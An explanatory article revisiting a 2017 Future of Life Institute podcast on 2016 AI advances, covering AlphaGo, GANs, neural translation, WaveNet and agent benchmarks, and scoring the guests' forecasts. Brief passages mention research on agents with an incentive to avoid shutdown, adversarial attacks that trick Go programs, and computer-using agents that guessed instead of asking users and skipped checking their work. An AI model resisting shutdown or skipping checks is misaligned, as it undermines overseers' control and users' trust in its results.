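# The Future of Life Institute's Podcast on the AI Breakthroughs of 2016, with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah

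## What was the episode, and who was speaking?

*AI Breakthroughs With Ian Goodfellow And Richard Mallah* (2017) is a 54-minute podcast episode about advances in AI during 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released it on 31 January 2017. Ariel Conn, FLI's director of media and communications, interviewed Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at OpenAI, and Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects. The audio is on FLI's episode page, and Conn (2017) published the full transcript on the institute's main site.

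The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, does educational outreach, and advocates at the United Nations, in the US government and in the European Union.

Conn opened with a recap of the field's history, then turned to AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The conversation moved on to generative models, which produce new speech, images or molecules; neural networks that design other neural networks; Google's new translation system; and Universe, OpenAI's software for training one agent on many computer games. The guests also brought up learning from one or a few examples, and attacks that fool learning systems. For 2017 they expected more work on unsupervised learning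 (learning from unlabelled data) and on detecting fake news and fake media. Conn finished by asking what worried them and what gave them hope. Both worried about jobs, and Mallah also worried about how quickly systems were becoming more general. Their hopes were new medicines and less drudgery at work.

### The guests

Goodfellow was best known for inventing the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that improve by competing, and as lead author of a textbook on deep learning. He had been at OpenAI for less than a year: the Wikipedia article *Ian Goodfellow* dates his move there from Google to March 2016. He soon returned to Google. In Mila's *Spotlight on our Alumni*, an interview with the Montreal institute that grew out of his old laboratory, he says that he led a "red team" at Google Brain studying attacks on machine learning, and then worked from 2019 to 2022 as a director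 of machine learning at Apple. (His summary skips OpenAI altogether.)

He then moved to DeepMind in July 2022. The Decoder's *Apple's office policy drives a leading AI researcher to Google's Deepmind* (2022) attributed his departure from Apple to a rule requiring three days a week in the office. Goodfellow told Mila that he had grown more worried about climate change, and that a DeepMind paper on controlling fusion reactors gave him a way to act on that worry. Both accounts can be true, since the first explains why he left Apple and the second why he chose DeepMind. In October 2025 he was still posting about his fusion work as a research scientist at DeepMind (Goodfellow, 2025).

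Mallah came from industry. According to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which he later founded, he holds a degree in intelligent systems from Columbia University, headed enterprise risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis, and joined FLI in 2014. By January 2017 he was also advising several AI companies. CARMA works on risk assessment, policy strategy and technical safety. SCAI's *Richard Mallah* (2025) lists him as CARMA's executive director and, part-time, as FLI's principal AI safety strategist.

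Mallah more often surveyed the wider field, and three times he passed a request for a definition to Goodfellow, who had written the book. Goodfellow also had a stake in the year's work. He had invented GANs, his employer had made Universe, and one of the attack papers he praised was his own. He was therefore not a neutral judge of what had mattered in 2016, though that doesn't make his account wrong.

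### The ideas they relied on

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from data. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of their connections, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next units. Goodfellow began his explanation with the brain, where each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and a long chain of neurons can respond to something as specific as one celebrity's face. "Deep" refers to the length of the chain, and he compared a shallow network to a very short computer program.

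Goodfellow compared the way such a program finds good connection strengths to walking down into a valley. The current strengths are a position on a map, and the height of the ground there is how badly the network is doing. To improve, the program finds the steepest direction down and takes a step. This is gradient descent, which Goodfellow traced back to the French mathematician Augustin Cauchy in the 1840s. In symbols, each strength *w* changes to *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*), where *η* sets the length of the step.

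The difficulty is finding the slope when there are a great many strengths, and backpropagation is the calculation that does it. Take the smallest chain, two connections in a row, with strengths 2 and 3 and an input of 1. The output is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Suppose the right answer is 5 and the error is the square of the miss, so the error is 1. Calculus then gives these slopes:

- for the strength of 2: 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6
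- for the strength of 3: 2 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 4

Subtracting a hundredth of its slope from each strength gives new strengths of 1.94 and 2.96. The output falls to about 5.74 and the error from 1 to about 0.55. Both slopes contain the factor 2 × (6 − 5). Backpropagation computes such shared factors once as it works back along the chain from the error at the output, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every connection in the network.

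Goodfellow's valley analogy is sound, except that he said the steps eventually lead to the bottom. That is true for a smooth bowl and steps of a sensible size, but the error surface of a real network can have many dips and flat stretches, so gradient descent is guaranteed only to reach a lower point, not the lowest one.

The guests used the term "reinforcement learning" without defining it. It means training a program by trial and error, where the program is told only how well it did and is never shown the right move. In the following year's edition, *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained that this is harder for tasks like setting a table or holding a conversation, which don't come with a score as a game does. Someone has to find another way of telling the system what counts as success.

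Goodfellow told Conn that a generative model creates new experiences that resemble past ones. He gave a more exact explanation years later in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, an interview with Bauman (2025). A collection of face photographs comes from a probability distribution in which some arrangements of pixels are likely and most are nearly impossible. The model learns that distribution and draws new samples from it. Training a model only in this way pushes it to stay inside the distribution, so Goodfellow credited GANs with imagination but not creativity.

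### Their history of the field

Mallah began with Alan Turing in the 1940s and the founding of AI as a field in the mid-1950s, when its founders badly underestimated the work ahead. By the 1980s, he said, researchers were hand-coding the features that a vision or speech program should look for, and they regarded neural networks as toys, mainly because the hardware was so slow. He didn't mention that neural networks were also held back by the dominance of their main rival, symbolic AI, which treated intelligence as logic and rules. National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) describes symbolic AI as so dominant in the 1970s and 1980s that Hinton's belief in learning networks was close to heresy.

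Conn asked how modern networks differed from those of the 1980s, and Goodfellow doubted there was much of a dividing line. His main example was the convolutional network, which slides a small grid of connection strengths across an image to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. Kunihiko Fukushima developed the basic design in the early 1980s but had no effective way to train it. Yann LeCun then combined that kind of design with backpropagation. Goodfellow said it then took decades of growth in computing power and data before such networks could recognise objects at close to human level.

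Goodfellow said the turning point for networks without that special structure came in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators trained one with three layers. By the time of the recording, researchers often trained networks with more than a thousand layers, using other methods. Goodfellow thought the 2006 result mattered mostly because it changed expectations, since many people had believed that training deep networks was mathematically infeasible. He compared it to the first four-minute mile, which other runners matched once they knew it could be done.

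Goodfellow was more critical of the years from 2006 to 2012. He said much of the work from that period was later discarded, and that Hinton himself had called a lot of it a distraction. The networks of 2017 looked more like those of the 1980s than those of 2011. Mallah had just described the same years as steady, compounding progress that the public notices only when a machine passes some milestone. The two accounts partly conflict, and the events of 2012 favour Goodfellow's, since the system that won that year was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

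Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built that system, later known as AlexNet, at the University of Toronto. It won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Goodfellow told Conn that the team had "half the error rate of the second place team". The published figures are about 15.3% for the winner and 26.2% for the runner-up, counting an error whenever the right label is missing from a program's five best guesses. The winner's rate was about 58% of the runner-up's, so "half" was a generous rounding, but Goodfellow was right that the margin was very wide.

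He also said that the core technologies behind the win (deep networks, gradient descent and backpropagation) all existed in the 1980s. Those three did, but the 2012 team also relied on graphics processors and newer training techniques, such as switching off units at random so that the network would not depend too heavily on any one.

### One of a series

FLI's yearly reviews began in writing. In *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, Mallah (2015) sorted that year's advances under five headings, from learning across different environments to fine motor skills in robots. None of the headings was safety. His examples included a single network that played several Atari games and a system that answered geometry questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. He ended with his expectations for 2016, which included "an AI finally dominating the game of Go", and AlphaGo's victory came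 less than three months later. Conn remarked in the January 2017 episode that most researchers had thought such a win was still years away, but nobody mentioned Mallah's published forecast.

The next review was a team podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), released on 30 December 2016. It covered the institute's whole year, including its campaign on nuclear weapons, and it was here that the year's safety research got its hearing. Victoria Krakovna, an FLI co-founder who had recently joined DeepMind, picked out four pieces of work:

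- cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, from Stuart Russell's laboratory, on how a system can learn what people want it to pursue
- safely interruptible agents, from DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on systems with no incentive to avoid being shut down
- logical induction, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them
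- "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda from Google Brain

A month later Conn, Goodfellow and Mallah discussed none of these papers, although Conn asked twice what else from the year deserved mention. Goodfellow once answered by talking about attacks on learning systems, which he linked to the problem of controlling AI, and Mallah touched on safety techniques when Conn asked about his worries. They most likely left the papers out because the Future of Life Institute had already covered them. Krakovna had just praised them, and "Concrete Problems" had its own episode in August 2016, with Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, and the risk researcher Seth Baum. Still, anyone who heard only the January episode would have learned about a year of rapid technical progress and very little about the research field growing around its dangers.

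The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated 2 February, leads with the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of principles for beneficial AI that came out of a conference FLI had just held in California. It announces the episode further down, after five videos from the conference.

The split between technical progress and safety did not last. For the edition on 2017, released on 31 January 2018, Conn let her guests, Mallah and Finn, choose the topics, and technical safety got its own segment. Mallah described a method for learning from human preferences in which a system shows a person pairs of short clips of possible behaviour and the person picks the better one, much as an optometrist asks which lens is clearer. The system learns what to aim for from many such choices. This is one answer to Finn's problem of tasks that come without a score. Nobody used the edition to check the previous year's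 forecasts. Unsupervised learning came up as one of the year's advances, but nobody mentioned that Mallah had predicted it.

By the edition covering 2018, the Future of Life Institute was calling the series its annual "AI breakthroughs" podcast. That edition's guests, Roman Yampolskiy and David Krueger, both worked on AI safety. Among other topics, they and Conn discussed why talk of "breakthroughs" can be misleading.

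## What did the guests think 2016 had shown, and were they right?

Goodfellow drew two general lessons from the year, and Mallah disputed neither. Goodfellow cited AlphaGo as evidence that AI had moved from copying human abilities to exceeding them, and Google's new translation system as evidence that one system trained on many tasks gets better at all of them.

### From copying to exceeding

Goodfellow told Conn that the exciting results from 2012 to 2015 came from networks that copied people. People labelled millions of photographs, and researchers were pleased when a network's labels came close to human accuracy. AlphaGo also began by copying people, learning to predict expert players' moves. It then practised against itself until it was better than the best human.

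Go is hard for computers because it has so many possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess. No computer can search all the possible games of either, so the DeepMind team trained networks that let the program consider fewer moves and look less far ahead.

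The team started with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. They trained it to predict people's moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. The team then had a copy of the network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After these games, training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

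The next piece was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. The team largely fixed this by generating 30 million games of self-play and training on a single position from each.

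During a match AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by simulating one line of play after another. At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest sum

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, from −1 (lost) to +1 (won). *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already visited it. The second term, *u*, is a bonus for exploring. It is large for moves that the policy network rates as likely, and it shrinks with every visit. Here are two made-up moves, with the constant of proportionality set to 1:

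| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus *u* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.10 / 10 = 0.01 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.60 |

The search follows B, although A has done better so far. It scores the new position at the end of the line in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, say 0.6, and a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end, say to a loss (−1). AlphaGo weighted the two equally, so the score is −0.2. B's average falls to (0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.05 and its bonus falls to 0.60 / 3 = 0.20, so its sum is 0.25. The next simulation follows A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

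Goodfellow's explanation was slightly wrong. He said that a computer can't simulate many games of Go to see how play will develop, and has to rely on something like intuition. A computer can't try every continuation, but AlphaGo did simulate many games to the end. The version that combined these playouts with the value network won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

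AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A larger version with a better-trained value network beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, reported that AlphaGo lost the fourth game and that the fifth was close until the end. Five games against one player are modest evidence for "better than the best human", but in January 2017, the month of the podcast, a later version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so Goodfellow was right about Go.

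His dates are harder to defend. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and programs had also surpassed people at checkers, Othello and Scrabble. Backgammon is the strongest counterexample, because a neural network had reached superhuman play through reinforcement learning long before 2016. Networks trained by reinforcement learning had also outscored people on Atari games by 2015. AlphaGo added a win in a game where hand-written knowledge had failed. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it, which left learning as the only workable approach.

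AlphaGo, too, still relied on imitating people. Silver and colleagues found that its search worked better with the policy network that imitated human players than with the stronger one improved by self-play. They suggested this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play settles on a single best one. The published program therefore used self-play to train its value network but took candidate moves from the network that imitated people.

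### Learning without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the next version, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games, and started from random play in 2017 with only the rules. A single network gave both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. For each position in a game of self-play, a tree search used the network to produce a better set of probabilities. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate towards the game's actual result. In a sense the program was still copying, but from its own search instead of from people. For example, if the network gave two moves an even chance and the search visited one four times as often as the other, training pushed the network towards 80% and 20%. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

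After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. The team also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. This is the best evidence for Goodfellow's reading, because it suggests that human examples had been holding the program back. Silver and colleagues had warned that expert data can impose a ceiling, and here they measured one. (Superhuman is not the same as unbeatable, since researchers later found ways to trick strong Go programs into losing.)

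*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, the resulting program, AlphaZero, beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Training took less than a day, although the team used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games.

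*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. But only the learning method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero isn't evidence that practicing chess improves play at Go.

All of these programs played games with exact rules and a definite result. Few human activities are like that, but mathematics can be, because proof-checking software such as Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning modelled on AlphaZero to search for proofs in Lean, and in 2024 it helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other developers used reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. By 2026 AI systems had settled problems that mathematicians had been unable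 to solve. Goodfellow's claim has therefore held up beyond games, most clearly where a computer can check the answer.

### Are GANs like self-play?

Images have no such check, which complicates a comparison that both guests made. Mallah said that AlphaGo's practice against itself resembled a GAN. Goodfellow added that GANs produced better images than earlier systems because they improved "through this same process of playing a game".

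A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers *z* into a picture *G*(*z*), and a discriminator, which gives the probability *D* that a picture is real. On the podcast Goodfellow compared the discriminator to an art critic. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had used police and counterfeiters, and they wrote the contest as

min over *G*, max over *D*, of: average of log *D*(*x*) + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))),

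where *x* is a real picture. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this quantity as large as possible and the generator to make it as small as possible. If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and fakes 0.2, the quantity is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If it can do no better than 0.5 for everything, the quantity is about −1.39.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator compares how common a picture is among the real ones and among the fakes. If one kind of picture makes up 3% of the real ones and 1% of the fakes, the discriminator should output 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 for that kind. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with such a discriminator, the generator reaches its lowest possible score, −1.39, only when its pictures have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

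That proof shows why the comparison with Go fails. A perfect generator matches its training data exactly, so a picture better than anything in the data would count against it if the discriminator could tell the difference. A Go program only has to win, and the rules don't require it to play as people do. GANs are therefore closer to what Goodfellow had called copying than to what he had called exceeding.

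The comparison does hold in one respect, since the opponent gets harder to beat as the player improves. Even there, Goodfellow (2017) is more careful in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, written around the time of the podcast, than he was on air. He notes that one can also see the discriminator as a teacher, since it shows the generator how the fakes differ from real pictures. The game people used in practice was not a strict contest either. When the discriminator confidently rejects a fake, say with *D* = 0.01, a small rise in *D* changes log(1 − *D*) only about a hundredth as much as it changes log *D*, which leaves the generator almost nothing to learn from. Practitioners therefore trained the generator to raise log *D* instead of lowering log(1 − *D*), and the two sides' scores no longer summed to zero.

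The proof also assumes away the hardest part, which is reaching the equilibrium. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees of getting there fail when both players are neural networks. In practice, a generator could learn to produce only a few kinds of convincing picture and ignore the rest of the data.

The guests' excitement about text-to-image generation was reasonable, if early. Goodfellow said that the 2014 breakthrough was captioning photos, and that by 2016 systems could generate a picture from a caption, which is harder because the model has to fill in every detail. Mallah recalled blurry images of 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels a year before, and put the new ones at about 256 × 256. But Goodfellow had to use real photographs in his tutorial to show what an ideal generative model trained on ImageNet's varied photographs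 would produce, because no existing model was good enough.

From about 2021, diffusion models, which are mostly trained without a competing network, replaced GANs for most image generation. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real pictures and having a network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. This is slower than a GAN, which produces a picture in one pass, but training is steadier because there is no second network to keep in balance. Image generation made its largest advances after most developers had stopped training networks against each other, whereas Go programs surpassed human players through self-play.

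### One system, many tasks

Goodfellow's other lesson came from Google Neural Machine Translation, which Google introduced in autumn 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes a network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each piece of a word in the original sentence into a list of numbers. The decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time, and a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each part of the original gets at each step.

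Goodfellow said the new system moved "a little bit more than halfway" from the old system's quality to that of human translators, which if anything understates the improvement. Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the new system closed 87% of the gap. Across the six directions tested, the figure ranged from 58% (English to Chinese) to 87%. However, the test was easy, with 500 isolated sentences per direction from Wikipedia and news sites. Human translators scored only about 5, which suggests the raters were not applying the scale very consistently.

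He was less accurate about the system Google had replaced. He described people studying the structure of language and writing software to match, which fits the rule-based systems of earlier decades. Google's old system was statistical and phrase-based. Like the new one, it learned from existing translations, but it translated short runs of words and then assembled them. His first description, "more hand-designed", was fair, because engineers had designed more of the old system's parts by hand.

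The multilingual result came from a follow-up. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one network on several language pairs at once. They left the design almost unchanged and simply added a marker at the start of each sentence to indicate the language wanted. Goodfellow said that pooling the data in this way could improve translation "across the board". The paper's results don't support that. They use BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference:

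| What one shared network translated | Results | Better than separate networks | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages into English | 8 | 8 | +0.05 to +1.27 |
| English into two languages | 8 | 4 | −2.11 to +0.90 |
| Into and out of English | 16 | 2 | −2.75 to +0.43 |
| Twelve pairs, largest network | 12 | 2 | −2.42 to +0.55 |

Every result improved in just one set-up, where all the translations were into English, perhaps because the network then saw more English text. In the others, sharing made little difference or made the results somewhat worse. But the shared networks were at a disadvantage, since the smallest twelve-pair network had 255 million connection strengths and the twelve separate networks had 3 billion between them. When Johnson and colleagues enlarged the shared network to 650 million, the average loss shrank from 5.6% to 2.5%. A fairer summary in January 2017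 would have been that one network could do twelve jobs almost as well as twelve networks, with far fewer connection strengths, and that the remaining loss shrank as the network grew.

### The interlingua

The shared network could also translate between languages it had not been trained on as a pair, such as Japanese and Korean. Goodfellow attributed this to an "interlingua", an internal code the network had developed in which a sentence has nearly the same form whatever language it came from. The network could turn a Japanese sentence into this code and then turn the code into Korean.

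This worked, but not yet well. A network trained on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish, in both directions, scored 24.75 when translating from Portuguese to Spanish. Translating into English first and then into Spanish with ordinary networks scored 30.91. From Spanish to Japanese, which are unrelated languages, translating directly scored 9.14 and going through English scored 18.00. In 2016, going through English was still the better choice for anyone without a little direct data. After some extra training on Portuguese–Spanish examples, the shared network reached 31.77, slightly above a network built for that pair alone.

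The evidence for a common code was also partial. Johnson and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity as it translated 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean. When plotted, the points clustered by meaning rather than language, much as Goodfellow described. In the Portuguese–Spanish case, however, many of the untrained translations fell in a separate region, and those tended to be worse. The team saw strong visual evidence of a shared code in several networks, but not all of them showed such clean clusters. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) later reported a significant improvement on untrained pairs from adding a component designed to produce a language-neutral code, so the code that had emerged on its own could evidently be made better.

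In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which soon replaced the translation system's design. It keeps attention but drops the step-by-step reading of a sentence, so training can process all the words at once. Developers then trained much larger transformers on general text, with no particular task in mind, and found that one model could translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs. This is what Goodfellow had hoped for when he used the translation result to argue for OpenAI's Universe project. "Better at all of them" is still too strong, because tasks can still compete for a model's capacity, but developers now routinely start from one general model where they once built a separate system for each task.

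There is now better evidence for the interlingua too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Internal features for smallness and for oppositeness were active in all three languages, alongside others specific to the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym", for example, the model gave a synonym instead. These experiments show that the model uses the shared features to produce its answer, while the 2016 plots could show only that similar meanings lay close together. Anthropic also found that the larger of two models it compared shared more of its features across languages, which fits the way the losses in Google's experiments shrank as the network grew.

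## Which of their technical forecasts came true?

Goodfellow and Mallah made six technical predictions specific enough to compare with later events.

| Forecast | Time given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech as realistic as WaveNet's, but fast enough for conversation (Goodfellow) | "the next year or two" | Google Assistant had it in October 2017 | Right |
| Agents that can play unfamiliar games and use a web browser (Goodfellow) | 2017 | OpenAI gave up on its platform by April 2018; such agents work fairly well in 2026 | Right idea, far too early |
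| More focus on unsupervised learning (Mallah) | 2017 | Good results in 2017; the basis of language models from 2018 | Right |
| Much more capable chatbots (Mallah) | "the coming year and many years" | GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 | Right, by another route |
| Learning from a few examples, which makes gigantic data sets unnecessary (Goodfellow) | None | Few-shot learning came from even larger data sets | Half right |
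| Networks that design better molecules than those they learned from (Goodfellow) | "future years" | One AI-designed drug did well in a small trial in 2025 | Promising, unproven |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts that other researchers made in the same period. The survey received answers from 352 machine-learning researchers, about a fifth of those contacted in May and June 2016. Taken together, they gave 20 of 32 AI milestones at least even odds of being reached within ten years.

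### Speech

WaveNet, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, generates speech as a list of numbers, or samples, that trace the shape of a sound wave. Goodfellow told Conn he believed it took two minutes to produce one second of audio. His figure was reasonable, though published figures vary. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a speed of 172 samples a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, one second of audio, which contains 24,000 samples, takes about 140 seconds to generate. DeepMind later wrote that early versions took hours.

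It was slow because each sample depends on all the earlier ones. WaveNet treats the probability of a recording as a product:

*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ given *x*₁) × *p*(*x*₃ given *x*₁ and *x*₂) × …

In training, the whole recording already exists, so the network can process every position at once. When it generates speech, it has to produce *x*₁ before it can calculate the probabilities for *x*₂, and it repeats this step 24,000 times for each second of audio. Extra processors don't help much because each step depends on the ones before it.

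The DeepMind team removed the queue by training a second network, the student, which starts from random noise. Its samples follow the rule

*x*ₜ = *zₜ* × *s* + *m*,

where *zₜ* is the noise at position *t*, and the student calculates *s* and *m* from the earlier noise values. If *zₜ* is 0.5, *s* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.3, the sample is 0.4. All the noise exists at the start, so the student can calculate every sample at the same time.

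The team trained the student using an ordinary trained WaveNet, the teacher, which scored how probable the student's audio was. Maximising that score alone would have failed, because the single most probable recording is close to silence. In a steady hiss, for example, the most likely value at every instant is zero. The team therefore also rewarded variety in the student's audio, and added a term that kept its loudness close to that of human speech, because without that term its speech tended to sound whispered.

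The student produced more than 500,000 samples a second, and listeners rated it 4.41 out of 5 for naturalness, the same as its teacher. The best older method scored 4.19. Van den Oord and Walters (2017) announced in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* on 4 October, eight months after the podcast, that the Assistant was using the new version. Goodfellow had guessed that a GAN or a variational autoencoder (another kind of generative model) would do it. The student was neither, though van den Oord and colleagues noted that it resembled a GAN, except that the student cooperates with a fixed teacher instead of trying to fool it.

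The survey respondents estimated that AI would take nine years to produce speech that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. That is a harder target than Goodfellow's, and WaveNet had not reached it in 2017, when it scored below human speech, which was rated 4.667 on the same scale.

### Agents

Goodfellow's hopes for agents were much too early. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) offered a thousand environments, including games and browser tasks. An agent received the pixels on a screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could use any program a person can. Goodfellow said OpenAI would spend the next year working on agents that could play any racing game after trying a few, and on agents that could learn to use a browser. OpenAI was more cautious in its announcement, writing that solving Universe would take an agent "far outside the reach of current techniques".

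By April 2018 OpenAI had moved on to another platform, Gym Retro. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) blames engineering problems for Universe's poor results. The games ran only in real time, without waiting for the agent, and the software that read scores off the screen was unreliable. Gym Retro avoided these problems, but its agents still adapted badly. OpenAI trained them on some levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and tested them on new levels, a much smaller step than moving to a new game. The earlier training nearly doubled one method's performance, but after about 18 hours on each new level the agents still performed far worse than people who had played it for one hour.

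Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's browser tasks, gave a more basic reason in October 2025, in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the project "way too early", because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never gets a reward. If a booking takes ten correct clicks in a row and each screen has 100 places to click, a random agent will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Karpathy thinks developers needed language models first, because training on a large amount of text gives a network some information about what a "departure date" box is for. The Sonic results support his view, because better engineering alone didn't close the gap.

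Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and these agents work well on short tasks. gentic.news lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of 369 desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. Agents do worse on longer tasks. Those in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take an average of more than 250 steps, up from fewer than 30 in the original test, and most require information from at least two applications or services. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% on them. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checking their work, but they rarely had trouble using the controls.

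Scores rose quickly after that, although the headline figures give credit for partly finished tasks. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, at about 40 minutes per task. On a modified version of the test, Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when a task has to be entirely right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

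The survey respondents expected it to take 12.4 years, until about 2028, before a system could play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a human novice after ten minutes' practice. The nearest current test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's software. These puzzles are simpler than many commercial games, so the survey's milestone may not have been reached, but its date looks much more accurate than Goodfellow's.

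### Data

Mallah's forecast of more unsupervised learning in 2017 came true, and he described an example from translation in the Future of Life Institute's next edition. A network processes text in one language and gives each word a position in a space, with related words close together. It does the same for a second language, using unrelated documents. The two arrangements have similar shapes because the things people talk about are related in similar ways everywhere. An algorithm can therefore rotate one arrangement to fit the other and find translations without training on translated sentences. Mallah said the results sometimes beat those of systems trained on translations.

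The bigger change came in 2018, with pretraining. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained the first GPT model to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then adapted it to specific tasks with labelled examples, and it beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 tasks. A few months later, in *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google trained a network on about 3.3 billion words of text. It learned to predict a selected 15% of the word pieces, most of them hidden, from the words on both sides. Neither model needed labelled text for pretraining, because the words to be predicted were already in the text.

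GPT-3 then made few-shot learning practical. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues put a few worked examples into the model's input without changing its connection strengths. On one set of trivia questions, the model scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. It had 175 billion connection strengths and had trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

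Mallah was also right that chatbots would improve, but he expected developers to improve them by combining the translation system's internal representation with structured information about the world. Training on raw text turned out to be enough to produce a very capable chatbot.

Goodfellow was right about few-shot learning but wrong about how much data it would require. His example was a system he had helped build at Google to read street numbers, which needed more than 10 million labelled images, whereas a child learns to read numbers from a handful of examples. He thought that once machines could learn this way, huge data sets might still give a company an advantage but would not be necessary for acceptable performance. That is now true for someone using a general model, who can often describe a task and supply a few examples, but not for someone training one. Patel puts the training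 data for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 50 times GPT-3's.

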